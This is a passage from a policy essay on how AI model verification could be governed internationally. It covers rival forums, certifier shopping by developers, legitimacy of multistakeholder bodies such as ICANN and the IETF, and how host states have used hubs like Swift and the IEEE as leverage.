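At the end of 2026 no forum has both the United States and China as members and a mandate to check developers' claims.

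| Forum | Who takes part | What it offers | Main gap for verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all 193 UN members | Discussion among governments and others | No power to inspect or certify |
| ITU | Nearly every state, plus companies | Standards for testing models | Its standards are voluntary |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 states by August 2026, including China and Russia | Cooperation on AI development and governance | No United States |
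| White House accord | The US government and American companies | Outside auditors and internal controls | No foreign government |
| Manchester Compact | The G20, if it agrees | Independent checks on developers | Still a proposal |

The UN has the widest membership but the weakest mandate. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes the dialogue, launched in September 2025, as an annual meeting on subjects such as safety and the compatibility of national rules. The United States came out against UN governance of AI the day before the launch. The first meeting took place in Geneva in July 2026, and Brookings reports that the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that at a parallel summit, the ITU's deputy head, Tomas Lamanauskas, called binding global rules essentially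 unachievable for now.

The ITU has gone further on testing, approving a standard in March 2025 for comparing foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products. ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025) says the standard should help companies improve their models and help users choose products, so it seems intended more for comparing products than for testing safety. CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* (2026) reports that a second, more general standard followed in December 2025.

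A Chinese state-backed research academy is leading an effort to turn the first standard into a testing system that its backers call global public infrastructure. As Stokel-Walker points out, whoever writes the benchmarks decides what counts as safe. If the system spreads, a developer could advertise a good score under a UN agency's standard to governments that have no laboratory of their own. The test may be good, but those governments would need an independent party to confirm it.

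China's influence there is partly due to American absence. In July the ITU also set up a group to write standards for trustworthy AI agents. *国际会议时间变了，“过去迁就美国，现在方便中国”* (留白, 2026), a Chinese news report, cites an ITU official as saying that the US government had approved the group but not joined it. The official hoped that OpenAI and Anthropic would take part. A state that does not take part in a forum has weak grounds to object to its standards.

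China has also founded its own organisation. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, with the broad aim of making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones among the founders. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN secretary-general António Guterres attended the launch and called the organisation a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative.

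Some participants at a Brookings meeting a week later dismissed the organisation as mostly for show, with no Western members and few African ones. The remark about Africa seems inconsistent with AsiaOne's list. *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reports that nine more countries joined within about a month. The organisation has not yet shown that it can test anything, but a regulator in a member state might well turn to it first for help.

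The United States has its own grouping, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals and had 25 signatories by August. It does not test AI models, but Brookings describes plans for a system to track shipments of chips and other goods, starting with a pilot at Panama's ports. A record of where chips went would help inspectors.

The State Department also drafted a letter to the 35 countries that had signed a separate American statement on AI, warning them that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". As of mid-August it had not sent the letter, which named neither China nor its organisation. Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and the Chinese-led body. Countries in that position can ask both sides for equipment and expertise, so they have good reason to resist pressure to choose between them.

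The White House accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month after that. If each company can pick its own auditor, this is certifier shopping with government approval, and the companies will choose before the standards exist.

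Britain's proposal could in principle bring the United States and China together, because both belong to the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for a "Manchester Compact", including that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of possible international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both countries on board. That will be difficult because, according to the headline of ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), each sees the other as the problem.

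### Setting minimum requirements

Regulators could require every certifier to meet a minimum standard of strictness. Lerner and Tirole, however, find that regulation cannot improve on private choices for mildly attractive products, and that partial regulation makes things worse for attractive ones.

In the earlier example, nobody in the model is better off if a regulator makes the sponsor of the strong product use the stricter certifier, with α = 0.5. Users have more faith in an approval, so the sponsor can raise its price by about 2.7. But the chance of approval falls from 80 to 53 per cent, so the sponsor's expected profit falls from 6.4 to 5.7, and users still only break even.

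But the model leaves out effects on bystanders. The stricter certifier rejects products with hidden quality between −6 and about −0.7, which the friendlier one would have approved. If low hidden quality means that an AI system helps people build weapons, keeping those products off the market could be worth far more than the lost profit. The case for minimum requirements is therefore strongest for dangers to bystanders and weakest for ordinary product quality, which buyers can mostly judge for themselves.

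The requirements should cover the terms that a developer would otherwise bargain over, such as the evaluator's access to the model, its right to publish and the pass mark. Any forum that set them would itself become a target for capture. States could reduce that risk by treating the requirements as a minimum and remaining free to demand more.

### Accepting foreign certificates, with audits

Mutual recognition lets developers look for the weakest laboratory, a risk that European medical device certification has shown. A manufacturer could choose among dozens of private certifiers, each supervised by its own national government, and a certificate from any of them allowed it to sell the device throughout the EU. In 2012 reporters from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph posed as the makers of a hip implant that resembled one already withdrawn over safety concerns, and found certifiers prepared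 to approve it.

From 2013 the European Commission and regulators from other member states joined national authorities in inspecting certifiers, much as Common Criteria members inspect each other. Some certifiers then lost their status or gave it up.

For AI, B could accept results from a laboratory in A if B's own inspectors can take part in the laboratory's audits and retest a random sample of the models it has tested. B must also be able to suspend recognition without A's permission. Retesting is costly, but a modest sample could deter considerable leniency because the laboratory does not know which results B will check.

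### Stopping developers from trying again

If an unsafe model has a 10 per cent chance of passing any one evaluator's tests, and evaluators err independently, a developer that tries five evaluators has a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^5) of at least one pass. Real evaluators tend to miss the same things, so the true figure would be lower, but trying more evaluators still improves the developer's chances.

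A regulator would want to know about an applicant's earlier rejections, but certifiers often hide them. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013), in *Fear of Rejection?*, give several reasons, including that applicants want to avoid the stigma of a public rejection. Secrecy also helps a top certifier, because people who see a product with a lower-grade certificate suspect that a better certifier turned it down. Evaluators are therefore unlikely to start publishing rejections unless regulators require it.

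Requiring each new application to list all earlier ones and explain how the model has changed since would be better than banning resubmission outright, because a developer that has fixed a real fault deserves another test. A regulator could check the list against the public log of registered tests proposed for evaluators. The requirement would also have to cover close variants of a rejected model, such as a copy with a little extra training.

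Regulators could also take the choice away from the developer. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment, published in 2013, in which some factories got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and faced random checks. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so random assignment may not explain all of the improvement. A pollution reading is also much easier to check than an AI evaluation. Even so, the experiment is some of the best evidence that auditors' honesty depends on who hires and pays them.

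### When rivalry between forums is useful

Merging all these bodies into one would end forum shopping, but it would also remove a protection against capture. Separate browser lists kept most users safe from the unauthorised certificates that the Croatian authority Fina issued. The IETF could give an informed reply to Huawei's proposal because it already had working protocols and people who understood them.

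When developers choose their own evaluators, the evaluators have a reason to be lenient because they are competing for the developers' business. If regulators choose instead, evaluators have a reason to be careful because they need the regulators' trust. A government may still want an easy test for its own industry, but jurisdiction B has no such interest in developers from jurisdiction A, and may even treat them too strictly to protect its own. Developers from A would then need a right to challenge an unfair failure, ideally before a forum that neither government controls.

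Competition between governance bodies suits some parts of the infrastructure much better than others. If the ITU, the Chinese-led organisation and the network of AI institutes each tested the same model, a regulator could compare their results and ask why they differed. However, the three bodies would still need to share a single record of revoked keys.

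## What makes a multistakeholder body legitimate

Rival organisations would share one record of revoked keys only if all of them accepted the keeper's right to run it. Jongen and Scholte (2021), in *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN*, define legitimacy as the belief that a body has a right to rule and uses it appropriately. People who believe this usually follow the body's rules even when a decision goes against them. A steward of AI verification would depend heavily on that belief, because it would have no police and its members could leave.

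Participation, fair procedure and good results are separate grounds for a right to govern, and a body can be strong on one and weak on another. If a steward removes a laboratory from its list of accepted evaluators, the laboratory might accept the decision because people like its own staff helped make the rules, because the steward heard its side and treated it like any other laboratory, or because the steward's past decisions had turned out well. A few excellent engineers meeting in private might get good results, but the laboratory would have no way to tell whether they had treated it fairly.

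### The multistakeholder claim and the states' reply

Supporters of multistakeholder bodies claim an advantage on all three grounds. A new attestation format affects chip engineers, cloud customers and security researchers in dozens of countries, and they may have more in common with each other than with their own diplomats. A national delegation usually presents a single position, but an open body also lets people who lost the argument at home speak for themselves.

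Open bodies also publish their discussions, so outsiders can see the reasons for their decisions. Diplomats, by contrast, can secretly trade a vote on AI for a concession on fishing rights. Open bodies can also get good results, because the people who run a system know what would break it and readily adopt rules they helped to write. The internet's names and protocols kept working under ICANN and the IETF while the share of people online rose from just over 15 per cent in 2005 to 74 per cent in 2025, according to a late draft of the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025).

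Many governments rejected this reasoning at the UN's World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), held in two parts in 2003 and 2005. They argued that only sovereign states had the right to make public policy for the internet, as Milton Mueller recalls in the Internet Governance Project's *The Power to Govern Ourselves* (2024).

A good argument for that claim is that the people at an open meeting have chosen themselves, and the billions of people who don't attend cannot vote them out. A company answers to its shareholders and a campaign group to its donors. A government is responsible for everyone in its territory, including people who have never heard of the meeting, and a democratic one can lose office over a bad decision. Governments can also pass laws to enforce what they agree to.

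Camelli and de Mooij (2026) report in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that 118 countries take part in none of the existing international initiatives on AI governance, and that more than 150 have no computing hubs for AI. They argue that if small clubs or the market set the rules, the rules will reflect the power of the few who build AI. Only the UN includes every state. They still want technology companies to take part, but warn that small states could end up negotiating with firms as well as with other governments.

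The states' reply is weaker on fairness and results than on participation. Many governments do not answer to their own populations either, and one vote per state gives Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, as much say as India. In AI verification, a government also has a conflict of interest, because it represents the people its country's leading developer might harm but also wants that developer to succeed.

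### What the critics would keep

Scholars of multistakeholder bodies often criticise them more than diplomats do. Raymond and DeNardis (2015), in *Multistakeholderism*, object that the word covers too many different arrangements. They count four classes of participant: states, intergovernmental organisations, companies and civil society. A multistakeholder body can include any two or more of these, which allows 11 combinations.

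Raymond and DeNardis look at how each body divides authority. At the ITU, companies can join the discussion, but only states vote on treaties. ICANN gives different powers to different groups, while IETF participants all have roughly the same powers. They conclude that the governance of several important internet functions is closer to industry self-regulation than to shared government.

They also find that the main players disagree about what a fair procedure is. Rich democracies accept agreements between states, with companies and others consulted. China and Russia put sovereignty and the privileges of great powers first. Many developing countries prefer established organisations where each state has one vote. Engineers like open argument, and companies are used to contracts and boards.

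Raymond and DeNardis recommend using multistakeholder governance for the tasks it suits and leaving other tasks to companies or states. They also advise the parties to agree on a decision-making procedure before they debate specific decisions. For AI verification, this means agreeing on who can suspend a key before anyone reports one stolen.

Hofmann (2020), in *The Multistakeholder Concept as Narrative*, argues that the multistakeholder idea remains popular, despite disappointing results in most case studies, because it promises to bring democracy to global decisions. She finds this promise so attractive to people that failures rarely count against the idea. At ICANN, a formal policy goes through at least 15 steps of reports and public comment, but the board makes the final decision on the advice of its staff. At the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual UN conference that grew out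 of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), participants have spent much time arguing about who belongs to which stakeholder group, and they still disagree about what the forum should produce.

Hofmann does not call for abandoning the multistakeholder idea. She thinks people need some such story to act together, and that another would replace this one. But she wants researchers to stop romanticising it. A body that runs AI tests should therefore have to show that its tests are good, and should get no credit merely for having diverse committees.

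Mueller's objection is the most useful for designing a steward. He argues that any organisation can call itself multistakeholder by inviting many people, so what matters is who decides. The founders of ICANN and the IETF did not use the word. Internet bodies adopted it during WSIS because it presented a loss of state power as an invitation to take part. Mueller would drop the label but keep the arrangement he thinks it hides, in which non-state actors govern themselves on a narrow technical task.

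Mueller does not expect this kind of self-government to work for AI as a whole. ICANN has leverage because everyone needs the same DNS root, but he calls it "truly laughable" to imagine all the interests in AI agreeing on one institution. Mark Datysgeld makes a similar point in the comments on CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*. He writes that anyone can copy and retrain an open model, so he looks for control points elsewhere, such as the supply of computing power. Both are probably right about AI in general. Verification is narrower, and parts of it do have control points, including the chip makers' root keys and the shared record of revoked keys. Self-government could work for that record, but it would help little in deciding which models are safe enough to sell.

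### What the UN decided in December 2025

The UN General Assembly adopted the outcome of WSIS+20, the UN's review of the WSIS agreements after twenty years, without a vote on 17 December 2025. TechRadar's *The UN just made a significant decision on who governs the Internet* presented it as a victory for the multistakeholder model. A coalition of technical organisations also welcomed it, according to CADE's *Technical Community Coalition for Multistakeholderism welcomes WSIS+20 outcome on internet governance*.

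Non-state actors gained when the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) became a permanent UN forum. Its supporters no longer have to ask governments to renew it, according to the Internet Society's *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF*. But the IGF cannot make binding decisions. Afnic, which runs France's .fr domain, quotes compromise wording that provides for a dialogue among governments at the forum, with other stakeholders taking part.

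The draft of 13 December reaffirmed multistakeholder cooperation in one paragraph and the sovereign equality of all states in the next, but it did not explain what happens when the two principles conflict. In the review, companies, engineers and campaigners sent in their views and governments adopted the text. Earlier that year, in CircleID's *Three Views of Multistakeholder Leadership in the Age of Sovereignty* (2025), the consultant Gregory Francis wrote that some people use "multistakeholder" to mean that many parties share decisions, while others mean "a form of chatter indulged by the UN". Both groups can claim the UN text as a success, so a treaty that called its AI steward "multistakeholder" without defining the term would not settle whether many parties share its decisions.

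### Who has confidence in ICANN

Jongen and Scholte provide the best evidence on whether people accept a multistakeholder body. Between October 2018 and July 2019, they and their team interviewed 529 people involved in internet governance: all 30 people who had recently served on ICANN's board, 132 of its staff, 305 participants in its policy work and 62 informed outsiders who were not active at ICANN. The interviewees rated their confidence in several institutions from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high).

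| Institution | ICANN insiders | Informed outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| IETF | 3.14 | 2.80 |
| Regional registries for internet addresses | 2.99 | 2.28 |
| ICANN | 2.54 | 2.18 |
| IGF | 2.02 | 2.52 |
| Respondents' own governments | 1.96 | 1.58 |
| ITU | 1.50 | 1.71 |

Jongen and Scholte point out that confidence tends to fall as the role of states grows. But most of the respondents had chosen to work at or with ICANN, and someone who wanted governments to run the internet would be more likely to spend time at the ITU. People also seem to like the forum they attend, since the informed outsiders, who were regular IGF participants, gave the IGF 2.52, almost exactly what ICANN's insiders gave ICANN.

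Confidence in ICANN also fell with distance from its centre, averaging 3.11 among staff, 3.00 among board members and 2.45 among participants in policy work. Only 41 per cent of invited participants agreed to an interview. If the rest had averaged 2, or "moderate", the average for everyone invited would be about 2.2, the same as for the informed outsiders.

In a second survey, 860 political and social leaders in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia, South Africa, the United States and international organisations rated 14 global institutions on a scale from 0 to 3. About half had no opinion of ICANN. The rest gave it an average of 1.7, which placed it fifth, behind the World Health Organization, the International Criminal Court, the UN climate convention and the UN itself. All four have states as members. The survey therefore gives no sign that leaders outside internet circles prefer multistakeholder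 bodies to intergovernmental ones.

Average confidence in ICANN was 1.93 in the United States but only 1.27 in the Philippines and 1.29 in South Africa. Russian leaders averaged 1.91 despite their government's long opposition to ICANN, though more than half of them did not answer. Among ICANN's own participants, however, those from Africa, Asia and Latin America were slightly more confident than Europeans and North Americans. ICANN has spent heavily on helping people from those three regions take part, which may have raised confidence among those who participated but not among others.

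High confidence among participants is also a poor test for capture, since the most satisfied participants may be the ones who captured the body. *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance*, a 2022 paper by Jongen and Scholte from the same project, found that ICANN participants saw substantial inequalities of power there and often considered them a problem. But it found no link between seeing these inequalities and having less confidence in ICANN. An AI steward could score well in a survey of its own participants even if a few companies ran it.

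### Who attends, chairs and writes

Counting who takes part is a more direct check. According to Jongen and Scholte, Europeans and North Americans are a large majority at ICANN's meetings. Four of ICANN's first seven board chairs were based in the United States, although its bylaws require at least one director from each of five world regions. Every IETF chair from 1986 to 2024 came from North America or Europe.

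Authorship of the IETF's documents has spread across regions more than chair positions have. North Americans once dominated authorship, but Europeans and Asians now write a much larger share than they did. Still, very few authors come from Africa or South America. Participants formally speak for themselves, but somebody has to pay for their time, and equipment makers such as Cisco and Huawei have been among the largest employers of authors.

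*The WebStand Project* (2010) examined who employed the participants at the World Wide Web Consortium, which writes standards for web pages and data. It analysed 20,697 emails that about 2,900 people sent to the consortium's mailing lists between 2002 and 2006. One person wrote 1,077 of them, or about 5 per cent. IBM, Microsoft and Oracle were the most active companies, and IBM had twice as many authors as Microsoft. Edinburgh was the only university or other public research body in the ranking of institutions. These figures are old, but companies can still pay people to read and answer thousands of emails.

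An AI steward should publish similar figures every year, including each participant's employer and main source of funds. Travel grants would improve regional balance but would not by themselves fix the lack of independent employers, because an engineer from Nairobi could still work for an American cloud company.

### Charles Mok and Sophia Bekele on ICANN as a model

In early 2026, two people with long experience of ICANN publicly debated what it can teach AI governance. Charles Mok, a research scholar at Stanford, wrote in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance* that ICANN grew out of unusually lucky conditions. The US government wanted to hand over the job, capable engineers were ready to take it on, and domain name fees could pay for it. People also wanted a single internet, whereas most countries want a choice of AI systems. Mok mainly regretted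 that AI governance lacks the bottom-up power sharing that ICANN at least attempted.

In CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* on 6 March, Sophia Bekele replied that Mok had ignored ICANN's record in disputes, where applicants could win a review and still get no useful remedy. Bekele has a stake in this because her company applied to run .africa, won its review against ICANN and never got the domain. She wants a new institution for AI, with developing countries co-writing its rules.

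Bekele also accused Mok of holding up ICANN as a model. Mok objected the next day that he had argued the opposite, and his article supports him. Bekele answered that Mok had called ICANN a "potential model" in a 2024 LinkedIn post. Mok has ties to ICANN as well, since he sits on the committee that nominates some of its directors.

Mok and Bekele disagree less than the tone suggests, because neither wants to copy ICANN for AI. Mok credits ICANN with including civil society from the start, which governments and companies have not done for AI. Bekele replies, in effect, that a seat does little good if the board can ignore a ruling against it. She gives only one side of her own case, but her general point is sound. A laboratory that wins an appeal against its removal from the list needs to be reinstated, not just given an apology or a refund of its costs.

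### Pairing a states' body with an industry body

Evan Leibovitch, a Canadian critic of ICANN, prefers aviation's model. In a December 2024 message quoted in Cohen (2024), he points to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency whose members are states, and the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines. Each has its own job and depends on the other, and Leibovitch argues that this prevents either governments or companies from taking full control. Airlines under heavy sanctions remain members of IATA, so the arrangement can survive serious conflicts.

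Leibovitch (2025) adds that in high-level consultations he joined, people often praised paired bodies and never mentioned ICANN as a good example. This is one critic's recollection, but paired bodies could be useful in AI verification. An industry body could maintain the message formats and software, while an intergovernmental body could set the minimum requirements for tests and inspect national regulators. Cohen, who agrees with much of Leibovitch's criticism, thinks ICANN went wrong by taking on public policy as well as technical work.

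Aviation also shows a weakness in the pairing. ICAO audits governments, which certify aircraft. In the United States, the regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. ICAO, with its separate headquarters in Montreal, could not prevent a national regulator from relying too much on the company it was supposed to check.

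Membership is another difficulty for intergovernmental bodies. Taiwan is not a member of ICAO because it is not in the UN, and ICAO did not invite it to the 2016 assembly even as a guest. Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so an intergovernmental body that excluded it would have trouble overseeing their production. ICANN handles this better, since Taiwan sits on its governmental committee under the name Chinese Taipei.

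Airlines and governments also both want to prevent plane crashes, which everyone notices. By contrast, an AI developer may lose a great deal of money if it fails a test and nothing if the test is too lenient.

### When the body judges AI developers

That difference weakens all three grounds when a multistakeholder body moves from coordinating a network to judging companies. Results are the hardest to assess, because a flaw in a secret test could go unnoticed until a model that passed it causes harm. Until then, the body would have to rely mainly on fair procedure and the right people taking part.

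The people who know most about frontier models mostly work, or used to work, for the companies that build them. METR's founder, for example, came from OpenAI. Excluding them would make the tests worse, because they know best how a developer might cheat. But they can gain control of the body with far less than a majority.

Suppose a committee that sets pass marks has five seats each for developers, governments, civil society and independent technical experts. A change needs 14 of the 20 votes, so any seven members can block it. If two of the technical experts consult for the developers, the developers can veto every stricter pass mark, although they officially hold only a quarter of the seats. The committee should therefore count seats by who pays the members. A stricter rule would let developers give evidence and challenge errors in public, but not vote on pass marks or results. They could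 still vote on message formats, where a mistake hurts them too.

The people at risk are harder to include. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, the victims could be anyone, so they have no trade association to represent them. ICANN has a similar problem with ordinary internet users. It has a group to represent them, but Jongen and Scholte note that the group's members select themselves and have little regular contact with the wider public.

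The states' argument is strongest here, because governments are the only participants with a duty to people who will never hear of the committee. Governments of countries without leading developers make this argument most credibly, since they share the danger and have no company to protect. Without money for their own experts, they would have to depend on the developers' explanations. The UN General Assembly recognised in its WSIS+20 resolution that a lack of money and technical capacity keeps many developing countries from participating fully in digital governance.

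The International Labour Organization, which Hofmann mentions as a forerunner of multistakeholder bodies, takes another approach. Since 1919, each member country has sent two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate. Each votes individually, so a worker delegate can vote against their own government. This depends on independent trade unions, which some member countries do not allow, and people at risk from AI have no similar organization to choose a delegate for them.

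A steward could instead choose a panel of ordinary people by lottery from many countries. Experts can estimate how many more dangerous models a stricter pass mark would keep out and how many more safe ones it would fail. The panel would then decide how many useful products to give up for a lower risk of disaster. That decision does not require engineering training, and the people who would bear the risk have a better claim to make it than the companies selling the products.

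## The country whose law binds the steward

Even if all its members accept its right to govern, a steward still has to register, hire staff and open a bank account somewhere, and the country where it does so can then give it orders. The US could still give ICANN orders after the US contract over the DNS root ended in 2016. Some orders name the steward. More often, a government issues a general rule and the steward's lawyers decide what the rule requires, sometimes interpreting it too strictly.

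### Huawei's engineers and the IEEE

On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added Huawei and 68 affiliates to its Entity List. Supplying a listed company with anything covered by US export rules requires a licence, and the rules cover technical information as well as goods. The IEEE, the engineering institute whose Wi-Fi security method had beaten China's WAPI, is a New York corporation. In guidance issued on 22 May, IEEE (2019) warned members that even an email or a conversation could count as an export, and that violations could lead to prison.

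The guidance let Huawei's staff remain members, attend open conferences and submit papers. It prohibited shipping them an IEEE coffee mug from the United States. They could also no longer edit or review other people's papers before acceptance, because an unpublished paper is not public information.

Sixth Tone reported that screenshots of an email telling chief editors not to use reviewers from Huawei soon appeared online. The China Computer Federation said it would suspend all dealings with the IEEE, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *IEEE Lifts Restriction on Huawei Employees*. The IEEE asked the US government how far the restrictions went, and on 2 June the IEEE's president announced that Huawei's staff could edit and review again. In *A message from the IEEE President*, Moura (2019) explained that the institute had wanted to protect its volunteers from legal risk. The IEEE's revised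 guidance still kept Huawei's staff out of technical discussions on closed email lists.

The ban on reviewing lasted eleven days. In that time the IEEE changed its reading of the export rules on peer review, but the rules themselves stayed the same. No American official is known to have asked for the ban.

The damage to standards work, a side effect of the US government's own rule, lasted longer and took five years to undo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* (2024) describes three rules meant to repair it. A temporary licence in May 2019 let American companies keep working on 5G standards alongside Huawei, and the first rule replaced it in June 2020. But other listed companies also attended standards meetings, so American companies stopped sharing information there, and standards bodies became reluctant to meet in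 the United States. The second rule, in 2022, covered more of the listed companies but left out over 400 that the bureau had added on other grounds. Only the third, in July 2024, exempted standards work itself, regardless of who takes part. The bureau had concluded that losing American influence over standards was a bigger threat than letting rivals see low-level technology.

### Iranian banks and Swift

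Swift, a Belgian cooperative owned by banks, carries payment messages between more than 11,000 institutions. It does not transfer the money itself, but a bank that cannot use it struggles to make international payments.

On 15 March 2012 the Council of the European Union adopted Decision 2012/152/CFSP, which banned companies from supplying financial messaging to Iranian banks that were under EU sanctions (White & Case, *EU expands sanctions against Iran*, 2012). Swift (2012) announced the same day that it would cut the banks off, because as a Belgian company it had to comply. The United States had also been pressing for this, and a Senate committee had approved a bill the month before that could have exposed Swift itself to sanctions. After Iran's nuclear agreement took effect in January 2016, the EU removed many of the banks from its sanctions list and Swift reconnected them.

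In May 2018 the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement. The EU stayed in, and in August it forbade European companies to comply with the renewed American sanctions. In early November the US Treasury secretary warned that Swift could face sanctions if it served certain Iranian banks, and within days Swift suspended some of them. Swift calls the suspension "regrettable" and says it acted to protect the stability of the financial system, but it cites no law that required the suspension.

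Swift's registration in Belgium explains its actions in 2012 but not in 2018. The United States had no authority over that registration, but it could put pressure on the banks that own Swift and fill its board, because they need access to dollars. A steward of AI verification infrastructure in a neutral country could face the same pressure if its members, directors or suppliers depended on the American market.

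Being consulted gives a country little protection either. Russia's central bank joined a forum on the oversight of Swift in 2012, and in 2022 Swift disconnected Russian banks on the EU's orders.

### ICANN's licences and Ukraine's request

ICANN accredits registrars, the companies that sell domain names. It needs a licence from the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control to accredit one from a country under US sanctions. ICANN describes such a licence as written permission for particular transactions, usually for a limited time. Until 2022, ICANN warned applicants on its application form that it had no obligation to request a licence. *Work Stream 2 Recommendation 4.1.1* records that ICANN now commits on the form to applying for one, although the Treasury can still refuse. *Work Stream 2 Recommendation 4.1.2* states that ICANN has obtained licences in the past.

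ICANN's *Work Stream 2 Recommendation 4.1.3* suggests that some registrars outside the United States were applying American sanctions to their own customers because they mistakenly believed their contract with ICANN required it. The IEEE made the same kind of mistake, but US law may not have covered these registrars at all. A steward that accredits AI laboratories could prevent some of these mistakes by telling the laboratories clearly which country's sanctions apply to them.

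A steward can also be subject to court orders. In 2014 people whom Iran owed money under American court judgments asked a court in Washington to make ICANN hand over .ir, Iran's national domain. American judges then had to consider whether Iran should keep it. An appeals court refused the request in 2016, largely because of the harm that granting it would do to everyone else who relied on ICANN.

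On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke .ru and two other Russian domains, help revoke their security certificates and shut down the root servers in Russia. ICANN refused on 2 March, saying that it had to stay neutral, that its policies did not allow it to disconnect a country's domain on its own initiative, and that it could not revoke the certificates because other organisations issued them.

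On the same day, the EU published a regulation that banned Swift from serving seven Russian banks, and Swift cut them off ten days later. Swift professes neutrality as firmly as ICANN does, but the EU had authority over Swift, whereas Ukraine had none over ICANN. ICANN's refusal is good evidence that it won't punish a country just because another one asks, but little evidence of what it would do if the US government ordered it to.

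### What makes a steward a useful weapon

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained this pattern in their 2019 article "Weaponized Interdependence". Global networks tend to form around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by connecting where others already are. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut an opponent off, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the state also needs laws and agencies that can use that authority, such as a sanctions office able to punish a bank.

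The United States used Swift both to monitor payments and to cut off banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the Treasury subpoenaed records from Swift's data centre in Virginia to trace suspected terrorists' payments. Newspapers revealed the programme in 2006. The first Iranian banks lost access to Swift in 2012.

Using a hub as a weapon also encourages others to leave it. Russia began building its own financial messaging system in 2014, when Western politicians first talked of cutting the country off from Swift. Neither that system nor China's has come close to replacing Swift, so the threat of leaving may be slow to restrain the hub's host country.

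A verification system would be easy to use as a weapon if relying parties had to contact the steward for each check, and if the steward could treat one country differently from another. Nvidia's attestation service already has the first feature. The design makes a large difference:

| Design | What the host state could learn | What it could deny |
|---|---|---|
| Every check queries the steward's server | Who is checking which machines, and when | Answers to one country |
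| Laboratories need a certificate that the steward renews | Who works at each laboratory and who funds it | Renewal for one country's laboratories |
| The steward stores the tests or runs them itself | The questions and results | Testing for one country's developers |
| The steward signs one public list that anyone may copy | Almost nothing about who reads it | Updates, but only for everyone at once |

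The last row suits the record of revoked keys. If signatures were short-lived, the host state could stop the whole list within days by ordering the steward not to sign. But its own regulators would also lose current information, so this is a poor way to punish a single rival. Laboratories are harder to protect because somebody has to decide on each one separately.

### Moving to Switzerland

RISC-V is an open specification of the basic instructions a processor carries out. Anyone can design a chip around it, and the open-source security chip OpenTitan uses it. The foundation that maintains RISC-V started in Delaware in 2015 and had many Chinese members. In November 2019, six months after the United States added Huawei to its Entity List, the foundation announced that it would move to Switzerland. Its chief executive said that no American restriction had affected it so far, but that members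 worried about political disruption. The foundation became a Swiss association in 2020.

The move reassured foreign members and left American courts without a local corporation to give orders to, but it did not protect the American members. In 2023 members of Congress from both parties urged the Commerce Department to restrict American companies' work with China on RISC-V, and in 2024 the department said it was reviewing the risks. American sanctions bind US citizens wherever they live, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers American-made items anywhere in the world. A steward in Geneva that employed American engineers and ran Nvidia chips would still need advice on American law.

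Switzerland also has its own sanctions, and it adopted the EU's measures against Russia within days of the 2022 invasion. Wherever the steward is based, the host government is the one most likely to cause concern. The safest choice is a country without leading AI developers or chip makers, since it has the least reason of its own to interfere.

### Treaty immunity

When states create an international organisation, they can agree that the host country's courts may not hear lawsuits against it and that the police may not search its offices or seize its records. Staff usually have immunity for their official acts. These protections would shield a steward from the kind of litigation that has paralysed the African address registry in Mauritius. They would also make it unlawful for the host to take the signing keys.

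Other countries decide for themselves how much immunity to grant. In 2019 the US Supreme Court ruled that American law gives international organisations only the same immunity as foreign governments, which people can sue over commercial activities.

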